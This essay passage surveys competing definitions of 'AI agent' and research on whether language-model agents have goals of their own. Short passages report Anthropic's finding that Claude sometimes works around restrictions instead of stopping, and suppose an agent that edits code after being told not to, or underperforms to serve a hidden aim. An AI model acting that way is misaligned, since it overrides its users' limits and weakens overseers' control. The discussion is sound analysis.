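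The gap is too large for measurement error to explain, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Requests at work depend on earlier conversations and unwritten habits, and some may be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length. OpenAI's own numbers fit this explanation. If agents complete nearly half of the tasks that last several hours but reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, success falls slowly with length, and many of the failures on short tasks must have other causes.

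Work that depends on judgment is harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met its standard for employees.

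If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of short jobs, a user who gives it ten should expect about two failures and won't know in advance which jobs will fail. The user needs to check all ten results, much as they would check ten chat replies, but by then the agent has already changed the files.

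## What engineers, companies, researchers and governments count as an agent

Under one definition, a system is an agent rather than a chatbot if its model repeatedly chooses the next step, using results that no person has to relay. Hundreds of definitions are in use, and people were arguing about the word long before language models could act.

### An old embarrassment

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the use of "agent" in AI to 1973, when Carl Hewitt and two colleagues described programs made of "actors", each an active agent that plays a role on cue from a script. In *What is an Agent?* (1994), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings reported a remark Hewitt made some twenty years later, that people who worked on agents found it embarrassing to be asked what an agent is, much as the rest of AI found it embarrassing to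 be asked what intelligence is. Wooldridge and Jennings thought people could build useful things without agreeing on definitions, but they warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

Wooldridge and Jennings's weak definition of an agent is a system that works without direct control, deals with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Their strong definition also requires something like knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. Other researchers of the period added mobility, honesty or benevolence.

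Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a much broader definition in their standard AI textbook. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat qualifies because its thermometer is a sensor and its switch is an actuator. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook lists thermostats among its examples of agents, along with worms, airplanes and countries.

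This definition is too broad to separate a coding agent from a chatbot. Russell and Norvig intended the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but this would explain nothing about the calculator.

### Five definitions in current use

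Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines agents as systems in which "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It calls a system a workflow if programmers have fixed the order of the steps in code. For example, a program that has a model write an advertisement and then translate it is a workflow, however good the model is.

The boundary between workflows and agents is less sharp than the definition suggests. In a pattern that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a model decides how to split a task and hands the parts to other models. The first model directs much of the process, yet Anthropic lists the pattern among workflows. The company later described its Research feature, in which a lead model starts several helpers to search in parallel, as a multi-agent system. Those helpers use tools in their own loops, which may explain the different label.

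OpenAI defines agents by the work they do, not by how they are built. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced Operator, a product that controls a web browser, by saying that agents can do work for people independently. A press pack that October used almost the same wording, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user" (Willison, 2025). The definition excludes a chat model that only drafts text for someone to use, but it includes a program that backs up files every night, because a model doesn't have to make any decisions for a system to qualify. Operator itself arguably didn't meet the definition, since it frequently stopped to ask users for confirmation.

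Willison prefers a definition based on the mechanism: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, explains that the loop is the cycle of tool calls and results, and that the goal gives it a stopping condition. He left out the words "set by a user" because one model can set another's goal. He also left out memory because the earlier steps are already in the sequence the model reads. The definition excludes thermostats, fixed scripts, and game-playing programs that contain no language model.

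The broadest recent definition comes from Weber's (2026) survey of software built on language models, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, which defines an agent as "a prompt-and-response system component, with or without access to tools". This definition includes a plain chat model, as well as a component that reads a customer's email and picks the department to send it to. Weber wanted a name for the parts that make up larger systems, and a broad term is convenient for that.

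People in business often use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee. Under a strict version of this definition, even a good coding agent does not count unless it can take over a whole job. The term suggests this meaning because human agents already sell houses and answer support lines. As early as 1984, Steve Jobs predicted computers that would behave as if a little person inside the box were anticipating what the user wanted, and he expected them to mature by the early 1990s.

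Willison called such replacements science fiction in 2025, chiefly because software can't take responsibility for a mistake as a person can. Better models wouldn't answer that objection, which is about accountability. Andon Labs had already opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco when it put its AI, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm in 2026. Mona ordered 120 eggs during the first week of inventory, according to Willison, and Andon Labs bears the loss if they go to waste.

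The table applies the definitions to a thermostat and to four systems from the comparison with chatbots: a plain chat model, a script that issues refunds in a fixed order, an assistant that reads web pages and writes a report, and an agent that repairs code.

| Definition | Thermostat | Plain chat | Refund script | Research assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
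| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weber | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five definitions count both the research assistant and the coding agent as agents, but differ on what else to include. The staff-replacement definition excludes both systems because neither does a whole job.

### Willison's 211 definitions

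In October 2024, Willison asked people on Twitter to define "agent" in a single post. He collected 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. Another model or prompt might have produced a different number of groups, so the replies themselves, saved in *agents.md*, are better evidence of how much the definitions differed.

One reply defined an agent as "llm + memory + planning + tools + while loop". Another, with 175 likes, limited the term to systems that do long-running, open-ended tasks in the real world. Harrison Chase, who founded LangChain, wrote that an application is more agentic the more an LLM decides its control flow. A sarcastic reply called an agent a theoretical construct with no real-world applications, "perfect for impressing venture capitalists". Others thought an agent must be trusted to act on someone's behalf, which is close to the legal meaning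 of the word.

Willison tested these proposals by asking whether each would include ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Code Interpreter already worked the way later coding agents do, though few people called it an agent.

By September 2025, Willison believed that engineers had converged on defining an agent as tools in a loop. He had noticed that he was using "agent" in conversation without having to define it. Anthropic had adopted the same phrase, and OpenAI's software kit for building agents worked in much the same way. Many companies' APIs already let a model request a tool and receive the result. Mistral, a French AI company, advertised agents as autonomous systems that plan and carry out steps, which Willison took to mean a system prompt and a set of tools running in a loop.

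He limited the claim to people who build with language models, but it is only partly right even for them. A year later, Weber found that the terminology had not converged. Some authors require tools, others require planning, and others require that the model have some control over the order of events. Several chat platforms also use "custom agent" for a prompt that a user has saved for a recurring task, even if running it takes only one call to a model and no tools.

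Builders can agree on a design and still disagree about what "agent" means. Weber examined the coding agents of four major providers and found that they all reason and act in a loop and can delegate work to further agents. The term "coding agent" is probably clear when an engineer uses it, but "agent" alone might still mean a saved prompt.

### Minimum requirements

Bent argues that the loose use of "agent" damages research. Two papers at the same 2024 conference had "agents" in their titles. One connected several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train programs that played hide and seek. Tests of agents have the same problem, because each reflects its creators' assumptions about what an agent should be able to do.

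Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- The system's actions must change its environment in a lasting way that someone can observe.
- It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt to circumstances.
- It must keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Systems that pass then get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner passes. It is intermediate in autonomy because it can get around obstacles and return to its charger, but it scores lowest on learning. Simple chatbots and programs that only sort their input into categories do not pass.

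It is clear whether vacuum cleaners meet the requirements, but not whether some of the systems that set off the recent argument do. A research assistant that only reads web pages doesn't change them, so it fails the first requirement unless its report counts as a lasting change. A coding agent that starts each session with an empty history may fail the third, depending on whether an interaction means one step or one session. Bent treats language models with tools as borderline cases whose status depends on their design.

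Bent also treats learning inconsistently. Learning is one of the graded dimensions, not a requirement, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent although it can't improve with experience. But Bent excludes older expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, partly because they don't learn.

### Degrees of autonomy

An alternative to a stricter threshold is to measure how much an agent does without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels, named after the user's role. They illustrate them with a single agent, keeping its model and tools the same, and a single request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

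| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it, keeps some of the tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks which topics to pursue; the user can comment but can't take over |
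| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password, say, or permission for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Because the model and tools stay the same, the designer in this scheme chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can be at level 2, and a program that can only use a calculator can be at level 5. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at level 2, which is low for a product that OpenAI introduced as an example of an agent that works independently.

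They suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates. To find that level, a tester would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent reached a required score. But this procedure measures capability as well as design. Suppose the required score is 80 percent. An agent that gets 60 percent alone, 70 percent with approvals and 85 percent with advice is a level 3 agent. If its developers put in a better model that scores 85 percent alone, it becomes a level 5 agent, even if it still stops to ask for advice whenever a user is available.

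The levels still require a threshold for which systems count at all. Feng and colleagues include software that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. Level 1 includes suggesting the next line of code, so the scale covers autocomplete, which most people wouldn't call an agent. Levels are most useful for comparing systems that clearly are agents, such as a coding agent that asks for approval before every command and one that never does.

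### What governments count

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares eleven official and industry frameworks, reports that no major treaty or statute has a widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The European Union's AI Act covers agents under its general term "AI system", which includes machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The United States' main framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also has no separate category for agents. The UK's data protection regulator says agentic AI has no formal legal definition, and describes it as systems that connect language models with other tools and can "plan, reason, take actions and learn".

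The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, looked for common ground among existing definitions. Its report *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares them with the elements of its own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data and input. Autonomy was also common. Many sources, but not all, mentioned influence on the environment and the ability to adapt.

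The features that all 18 sources share, objectives and outputs, don't help much in identifying agents, because by the OECD's definition every AI system has them, including a spam filter. The sources differ on the features that might separate an agent from a spam filter, such as influence on the environment. The review also covered only certain elements, which don't include a loop that feeds results back to the model.

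Governments also distinguish "agentic AI" from "AI agents". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools where needed. It generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up complex work over long periods, so a lone coding agent would not usually qualify. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. Anthropic uses "agentic" more broadly than "agent". Its "agentic systems" include simple workflows as well as agents, so the program that writes an advertisement and then translates it is agentic but not an agent.

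Osmond and Jego object to this use of "agentic AI" because one model with tools can already do everything that makes agents risky. They also object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree, because they think the important change is from a single output to a repeated loop. But autonomy within a loop still varies by degree, from a person approving every command to nobody watching. Their own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

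### Different uses for the word

Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how every system worked, because people need the word "agent" for different purposes. Their definitions can therefore differ without any of them being wrong. Engineers want to know what to build, so defining an agent as a loop with tools is useful to them. Russell and Norvig wanted one framework for analysing robots, software and animals, and Weber needed a name for a component.

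Regulators mainly need to know who is responsible for a system, which matters more for their purposes than whether it is "really" an agent. The AI Act distinguishes the provider that develops a system from the deployer that uses it. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database, with permission to change records. The model's developer did not build the loop or grant access to the database. A definition that includes the surrounding program would cover the decisions that made the system risky, while one that covers only the model would direct the regulator to the wrong company.

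Even the meaning of a closely related term like "agency" varies with its users' purposes. Feng and colleagues say that an agent with few tools has little agency because it can't carry out many actions. The OECD's paper associates agency with forming goals independently and planning over the long term, and gives the thermostat as an example of a system with autonomy but no agency. Giving a simple program a hundred new tools would increase its agency in the first sense but not in the second.

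### Whether anything qualified in 2025

Other disagreements are about what existing systems can do. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, said that the so-called year of agents would more likely be a decade. He thought of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and said that existing systems "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate computers well, and couldn't remember what someone had told them.

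Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. He realised that Karpathy meant something else by "agent", and agreed that human replacements that keep learning were not about to arrive. But by Willison's own definition, good agents already existed in the form of coding tools.

Karpathy and Willison used the word "agent" differently, but they also disagreed about how well the same products worked. Karpathy had found Claude Code and Codex, which are agents by Willison's definition, unhelpful on a project of his own. He said they were good at routine code but kept misunderstanding his because it departed from the usual patterns on the internet. Willison considered coding agents very good at running tools in a loop. The two men may, however, have been giving them very different jobs.

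Part of Karpathy's list is now out of date. The best computer-use agents now score higher on a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark than people did on the original. The research intern that OpenAI believes it has built also comes close to Karpathy's standard.

The comparison with an employee has held up better. None of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the group's standard for employees. Agents can now save notes for later, but saving an instruction is much less than learning a job over months. Most of the decade Karpathy estimated is still left, though progress on computer use came much sooner than he implied.

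### Labels that sell

*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the innovation lab of France's data protection authority, attributes some of the confusion to marketing-driven labels and to the older term "conversational agent", which means a chatbot. A company that renames its chatbot an agent can therefore claim to be using an established term.

Companies also define agents differently. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares company definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on an LLM, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy is the only one they all require, and they disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consulting firm McKinsey says that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has probably met "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

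These differences in definition make adoption figures hard to interpret. CSIS cites a survey in which 35 percent of organisations had begun to use agentic AI. In a survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, about half of respondents used AI agents or planned to. Stack Overflow defined agents as software that works with little or no human intervention, and counted people who only used autocomplete separately. Under McKinsey's definition, people who had only asked a chatbot to write a poem would also count as having used an agent.

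CSIS is more concerned about testing and purchasing, especially by armed forces. A team can't design one standard test for "agents" if the term covers both a short script and a system that plans military operations. If a purchasing document asks for "agentic capabilities", sellers can meet the requirement with anything from a chatbot to a system with more freedom to act than anyone realised. Sellers can also exploit the vague term by calling simple automation an agent to raise its price, or by calling a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny.

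The brief makes a good case that such mistakes could happen, but its examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often they do. Under its remedy, buyers would have to specify where a system fits into their organisation's work, what it may start by itself, what needs a person's approval, and who is responsible when it acts. They could do this without settling the definition of an agent, because a buyer who knew that a system could send orders without approval would learn little more from hearing that it was an agent.

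There is some evidence that companies' labels aren't arbitrary and that the change from "copilot" to "agent" went along with a change in design. Weber examined 22 systems, including nine sold or described as copilots. A typical copilot works out what the user wants, passes the request to one specialised component and lets the user accept or undo the result, which takes two calls to a model. Products more recently labelled agents tend to plan several steps and show the user only the outcome, and coding agents have no fixed limit on the number of calls. But Weber classified the systems alone and relied heavily on companies' own descriptions, which weakens the study as evidence that their labels are meaningful.

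The word "agent" is even less informative when companies report how many agents they have. The software developer Boris Mann called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless in May 2026, comparing it to having 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs. A count of employees gives a rough idea of how much work they can do, but a count of agents may not, because one program can start eleven copies of an agent in seconds, and they may all do the same thing.

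### The missing question of training

Hardly any of these definitions mention how a system acquired its ability to act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Willison, Weber, Feng and colleagues and the OECD all define agents by what they do or how their parts fit together. Learning comes up more often, as in the UK regulator's description and one of Bent's five dimensions, but it usually means improving during use. In that sense, a thermostat that adjusts to a household's habits learns, while a model trained on millions of recorded actions may not, because it may retain nothing new after its release.

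One reply to Willison even required an agent to pursue general goals "without explicit pre-training step", apparently meaning without special training for the task. Pierre-Carl Langlais, who later argued that real agents are models trained to act, also replied, under his Twitter name Dorialexander. He described an agent then as a reasoning machine that could cope in the long run with bureaucracy and maintenance, and he didn't mention training either.

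A definition that leaves out training suits most of the people who need one. Engineers often swap one model for another in the same program, so Weber treats the model as interchangeable and identifies an agent by its prompt. Buyers and regulators can observe what a system does, such as issuing a refund, but not how it was trained, and developers disclose little about that training.

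## Whether an agent needs goals of its own

Definitions of an agent that leave out training usually still mention a goal, as Willison's and Bent's do. But "goal" can mean at least three things:

- A given goal is a result that someone asks for, as in "Fix the failing discount test".
- An explanatory goal is one that predicts what a system does better than other descriptions of it do.
- A held goal is one that a system pursues whatever anyone tells it.

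These come apart in simple cases. Suppose a coding agent has read the discount function and run the failing test when its user writes, "Don't change the code. Write a bug report instead." The table compares this agent, which then writes the report, with a thermostat and with the script that refunds customers for lost parcels:

| | Thermostat | Refund script | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given goal | The temperature on the dial | None; its programmers gave it steps, not a result | First a repair, then a report |
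| Explanatory goal | Keeping the room at that temperature, though describing the switch works as well | Refunding customers, until something unexpected happens | Doing what the user asks |
| Held goal | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not the repair, but perhaps following instructions |

The goal we use to explain the script stops predicting its behavior when, for example, the bank rejects a refund. Someone who wanted the customer to have the money would try again, but unless its programmers planned for a rejection, the script goes on to email a receipt for a refund the customer never got.

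A system shows that it holds a goal when it could follow an instruction to stop but carries on anyway. The thermostat and the script also carry on, but only because they can't process instructions. If the coding agent repaired the function after the user's second message, it would start to look as if it held a goal. The behaviour that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, is some evidence that Claude tends to finish tasks despite the limits people put on them.

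Engineers define an agent as pursuing a goal it has been given, while early writers on AI safety required the goal to be built in. In their scheme, as the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it, an agent pursues its built-in goal without further human intervention, a genie follows an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. Most coding agents count as genies under this scheme because they carry out a user's request and then wait for another.

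### Imitating agents without being one

Language models didn't fit this scheme well. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model like GPT is better understood as a simulator, which can produce characters with many different goals without having those goals itself.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates a similar idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without labeling the articles by author.

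The network's articles resembled those of individual authors. About 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. Given the network's internal state five tokens into an article, a simple classifier was 98 percent accurate at identifying which type of author the network was imitating. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote like that type 89 percent of the time.

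The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since one of its articles may contradict the next. Andreas concludes that it is clearly not an agent with intentions, although it can act like any of its authors from the right starting point. The encyclopedia example covers only beliefs, so for intentions Andreas cites a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that value high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

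*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the simulator idea to chatbots, using the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never settled on one at the start. In the same way, it doesn't settle on one character, but continues as any of the characters that fit the conversation so far. According to the paper, a chatbot acts, but not on its own behalf, and the simulator underneath has no goals at all.

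They also point out that the model can easily avoid the problem in the game by writing the object down where the user can't see it. Many agents do something similar when they write a plan before acting. The plan becomes part of the sequence, and later actions depend on it. A coding agent can therefore stick to one aim for hundreds of steps even if nothing in its parameters favours that aim over others.

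A model with tools can cause real harm even if it is only role-playing. Shanahan and colleagues observe that someone who sends real money to a real bank account because a model deceived them will take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part.

### What reward training changes

Imitation teaches a model to keep acting like whoever was acting before, whether careful or careless. Reward training scores every attempt by the same standard, so it reinforces whichever habits get the task done. This may be why, in the running-total experiments, earlier errors didn't lead to more errors in the models that reasoned before each answer.

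*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. An agent's goals would then belong to a character, though one much more stable than those in Andreas's encyclopedia.

The details of a task still come from the prompt, and a reward doesn't determine which goal the model learns. If developers reward a model whenever the discount test passes, "do what the user asks" and "make tests pass" earn the same reward as long as every user wants the test to pass. The two goals call for different actions only when a user asks for something else, such as a bug report. Developers therefore can't tell which goal the agent has learned by seeing it obey in training.

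Researchers have not settled how well the simulator picture holds after heavy reward training. Shanahan and colleagues described models that had not yet had such training, and warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down afterwards. According to Envisioning, a site with an entry on the persona model, Marks and colleagues also leave open whether their account will hold as later training changes and grows.

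### Changing course when the effects change

Agents can be defined by how they respond to changes in the world, which avoids arguments about characters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

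Their worked case is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances are

P(cheese | chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

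P(cheese | chooses left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that always chooses right may be trying to get the cheese, or it may just have a habit of turning right. To find out, an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time instead of 90, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will now choose left, while one with a habit will keep choosing right. An equally good test is to make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose.

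A thermostat fails this kind of test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the refund script and its programmers.

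It also applies to most models trained by reward. Their policies are frozen once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced different policies. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Most working definitions of an agent ignore this role of training.

The coding agent's parameters are frozen too, but it can adapt within a run. Suppose the shop has moved its price calculation to another file, so editing `discount.py` no longer does anything. The agent makes the usual edit, finds that the test still fails, and looks for the other file. Its policy p(a | h) stays the same and only the history h changes, but this is also true of a person if h includes everything the person has ever learned. If adapting through the history counts, the coding agent qualifies without its training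 process.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Their method starts with a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese. For every possible level of success at that goal, they work out the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the one that best predicts what the system does. The score is how much better that policy's predictions are, in average log probability, than those of a policy that chooses at random.

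Suppose a mouse on a floor without ice can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum rises with more decisions or more options, because there are more chances to see evidence of a goal.

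A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts reliable failure as no more accidental than reliable success. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.) A thermostat that always makes the right choice for its room therefore gets the maximum score, and would keep it if the heater began to cool the room instead. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure because it was based only on what a system actually does, so a system that suited its environment by luck could be mistaken for one with an aim. That criticism seems to apply here too.

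The choice of candidate goals also matters. If "doing exactly what it did" counts as a goal, it perfectly predicts any system that always does the same thing in the same situation. The score is informative only if the system could have failed to fit the candidate goals.

The measure also doesn't distinguish trying from succeeding. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell might go the right way 55 percent of the time and score only 0.005.

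### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses its abilities, while a strong model that uses only some of its abilities scores less.

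In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each reading is typically off by 10 percent. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 16.8 centimetres if it measured carefully, but its towers average only 16.2. It gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

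To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one test, they asked each model only to measure the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well every time. In other tasks, the models divided blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either on paper or by stacking them despite random disturbances. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

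No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which was impossible for any block.

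The length of the model's input doesn't fully explain this. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they did the whole task on their own. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about them.

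These are old models, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The scores also cover only goals the models were given. If training has taught a model to keep its answers short, measuring each block once may serve that aim very well. A low score on the given goal could then be a sign that the model has a goal of its own.

### Looking inside the model

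A related difficulty is that an agent that makes a wrong move may be pursuing its goal with mistaken beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole map in the prompt. The model made the best available move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time on the largest.

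When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still reached the goal 98.9 percent of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys in games usually help. Such a habit can explain the detour, which the model's given goal can't, because nobody had asked for the key.

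Small networks were trained to decode the model's representation of the map by reading the contents of each square from its internal activity. The decoded maps were right about roughly 70 percent of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one, so many errors may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

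Some of the matches counted in that figure will be chance, because several moves are often equally good. Overall, the real map explained the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to shift the apparent position of the agent or the goal, its choices changed only when they altered all its layers at once. They regard a causal link between these internal maps and the model's behaviour as still unproven.

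### Beliefs and desires

Some philosophers argue that language-model agents already have goals in the ordinary sense. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make this case for systems that combine a language model with written records of observations, plans and aims. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants run on GPT-3.5. One inhabitant's initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went around town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

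Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the main theories of what a desire is:

- On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The inhabitant acted in just such ways.
- On another, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational explains its behaviour well. Without the party, its conversations that day have little in common.
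- A third requires an internal representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour. The inhabitant's aim is an English sentence in its memory, and the program uses that sentence to produce its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that, on some theories, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it, so an agent without conscious experience would have no desires. They reply that most theories don't tie desire to consciousness in this way.

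They doubt, however, that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) is more favourable to the models, and argues that some of their behaviour is evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions. It reasons that attributing these to a model gives a simpler explanation of how it can refer to new things than the details of its workings do.

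The most serious objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to fictional characters. A novelist may give her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then work out at every step what each would do. The characters' behaviour fits all three theories, yet nobody thinks they really want anything. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that a chatbot is playing a part, the party planner may be a character of the same kind.

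Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with the example of a marionette, which has no desires, however lifelike its movements, because the explanation of each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour can be explained without another mind's thoughts about that behaviour. The novelist's characters fail this test, but the party planner passes as long as the language model isn't a mind that thinks about what the planner should do.

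The reply therefore works best if the language model has no beliefs or desires of its own. If it has them, the model starts to look like the novelist, and the party planner like one of her characters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who compare the model to a cerebral cortex, could respond that it is part of the agent, much as a brain is part of a person. But then whether the planner has desires depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary, as did the engineers' disagreement about the harness.
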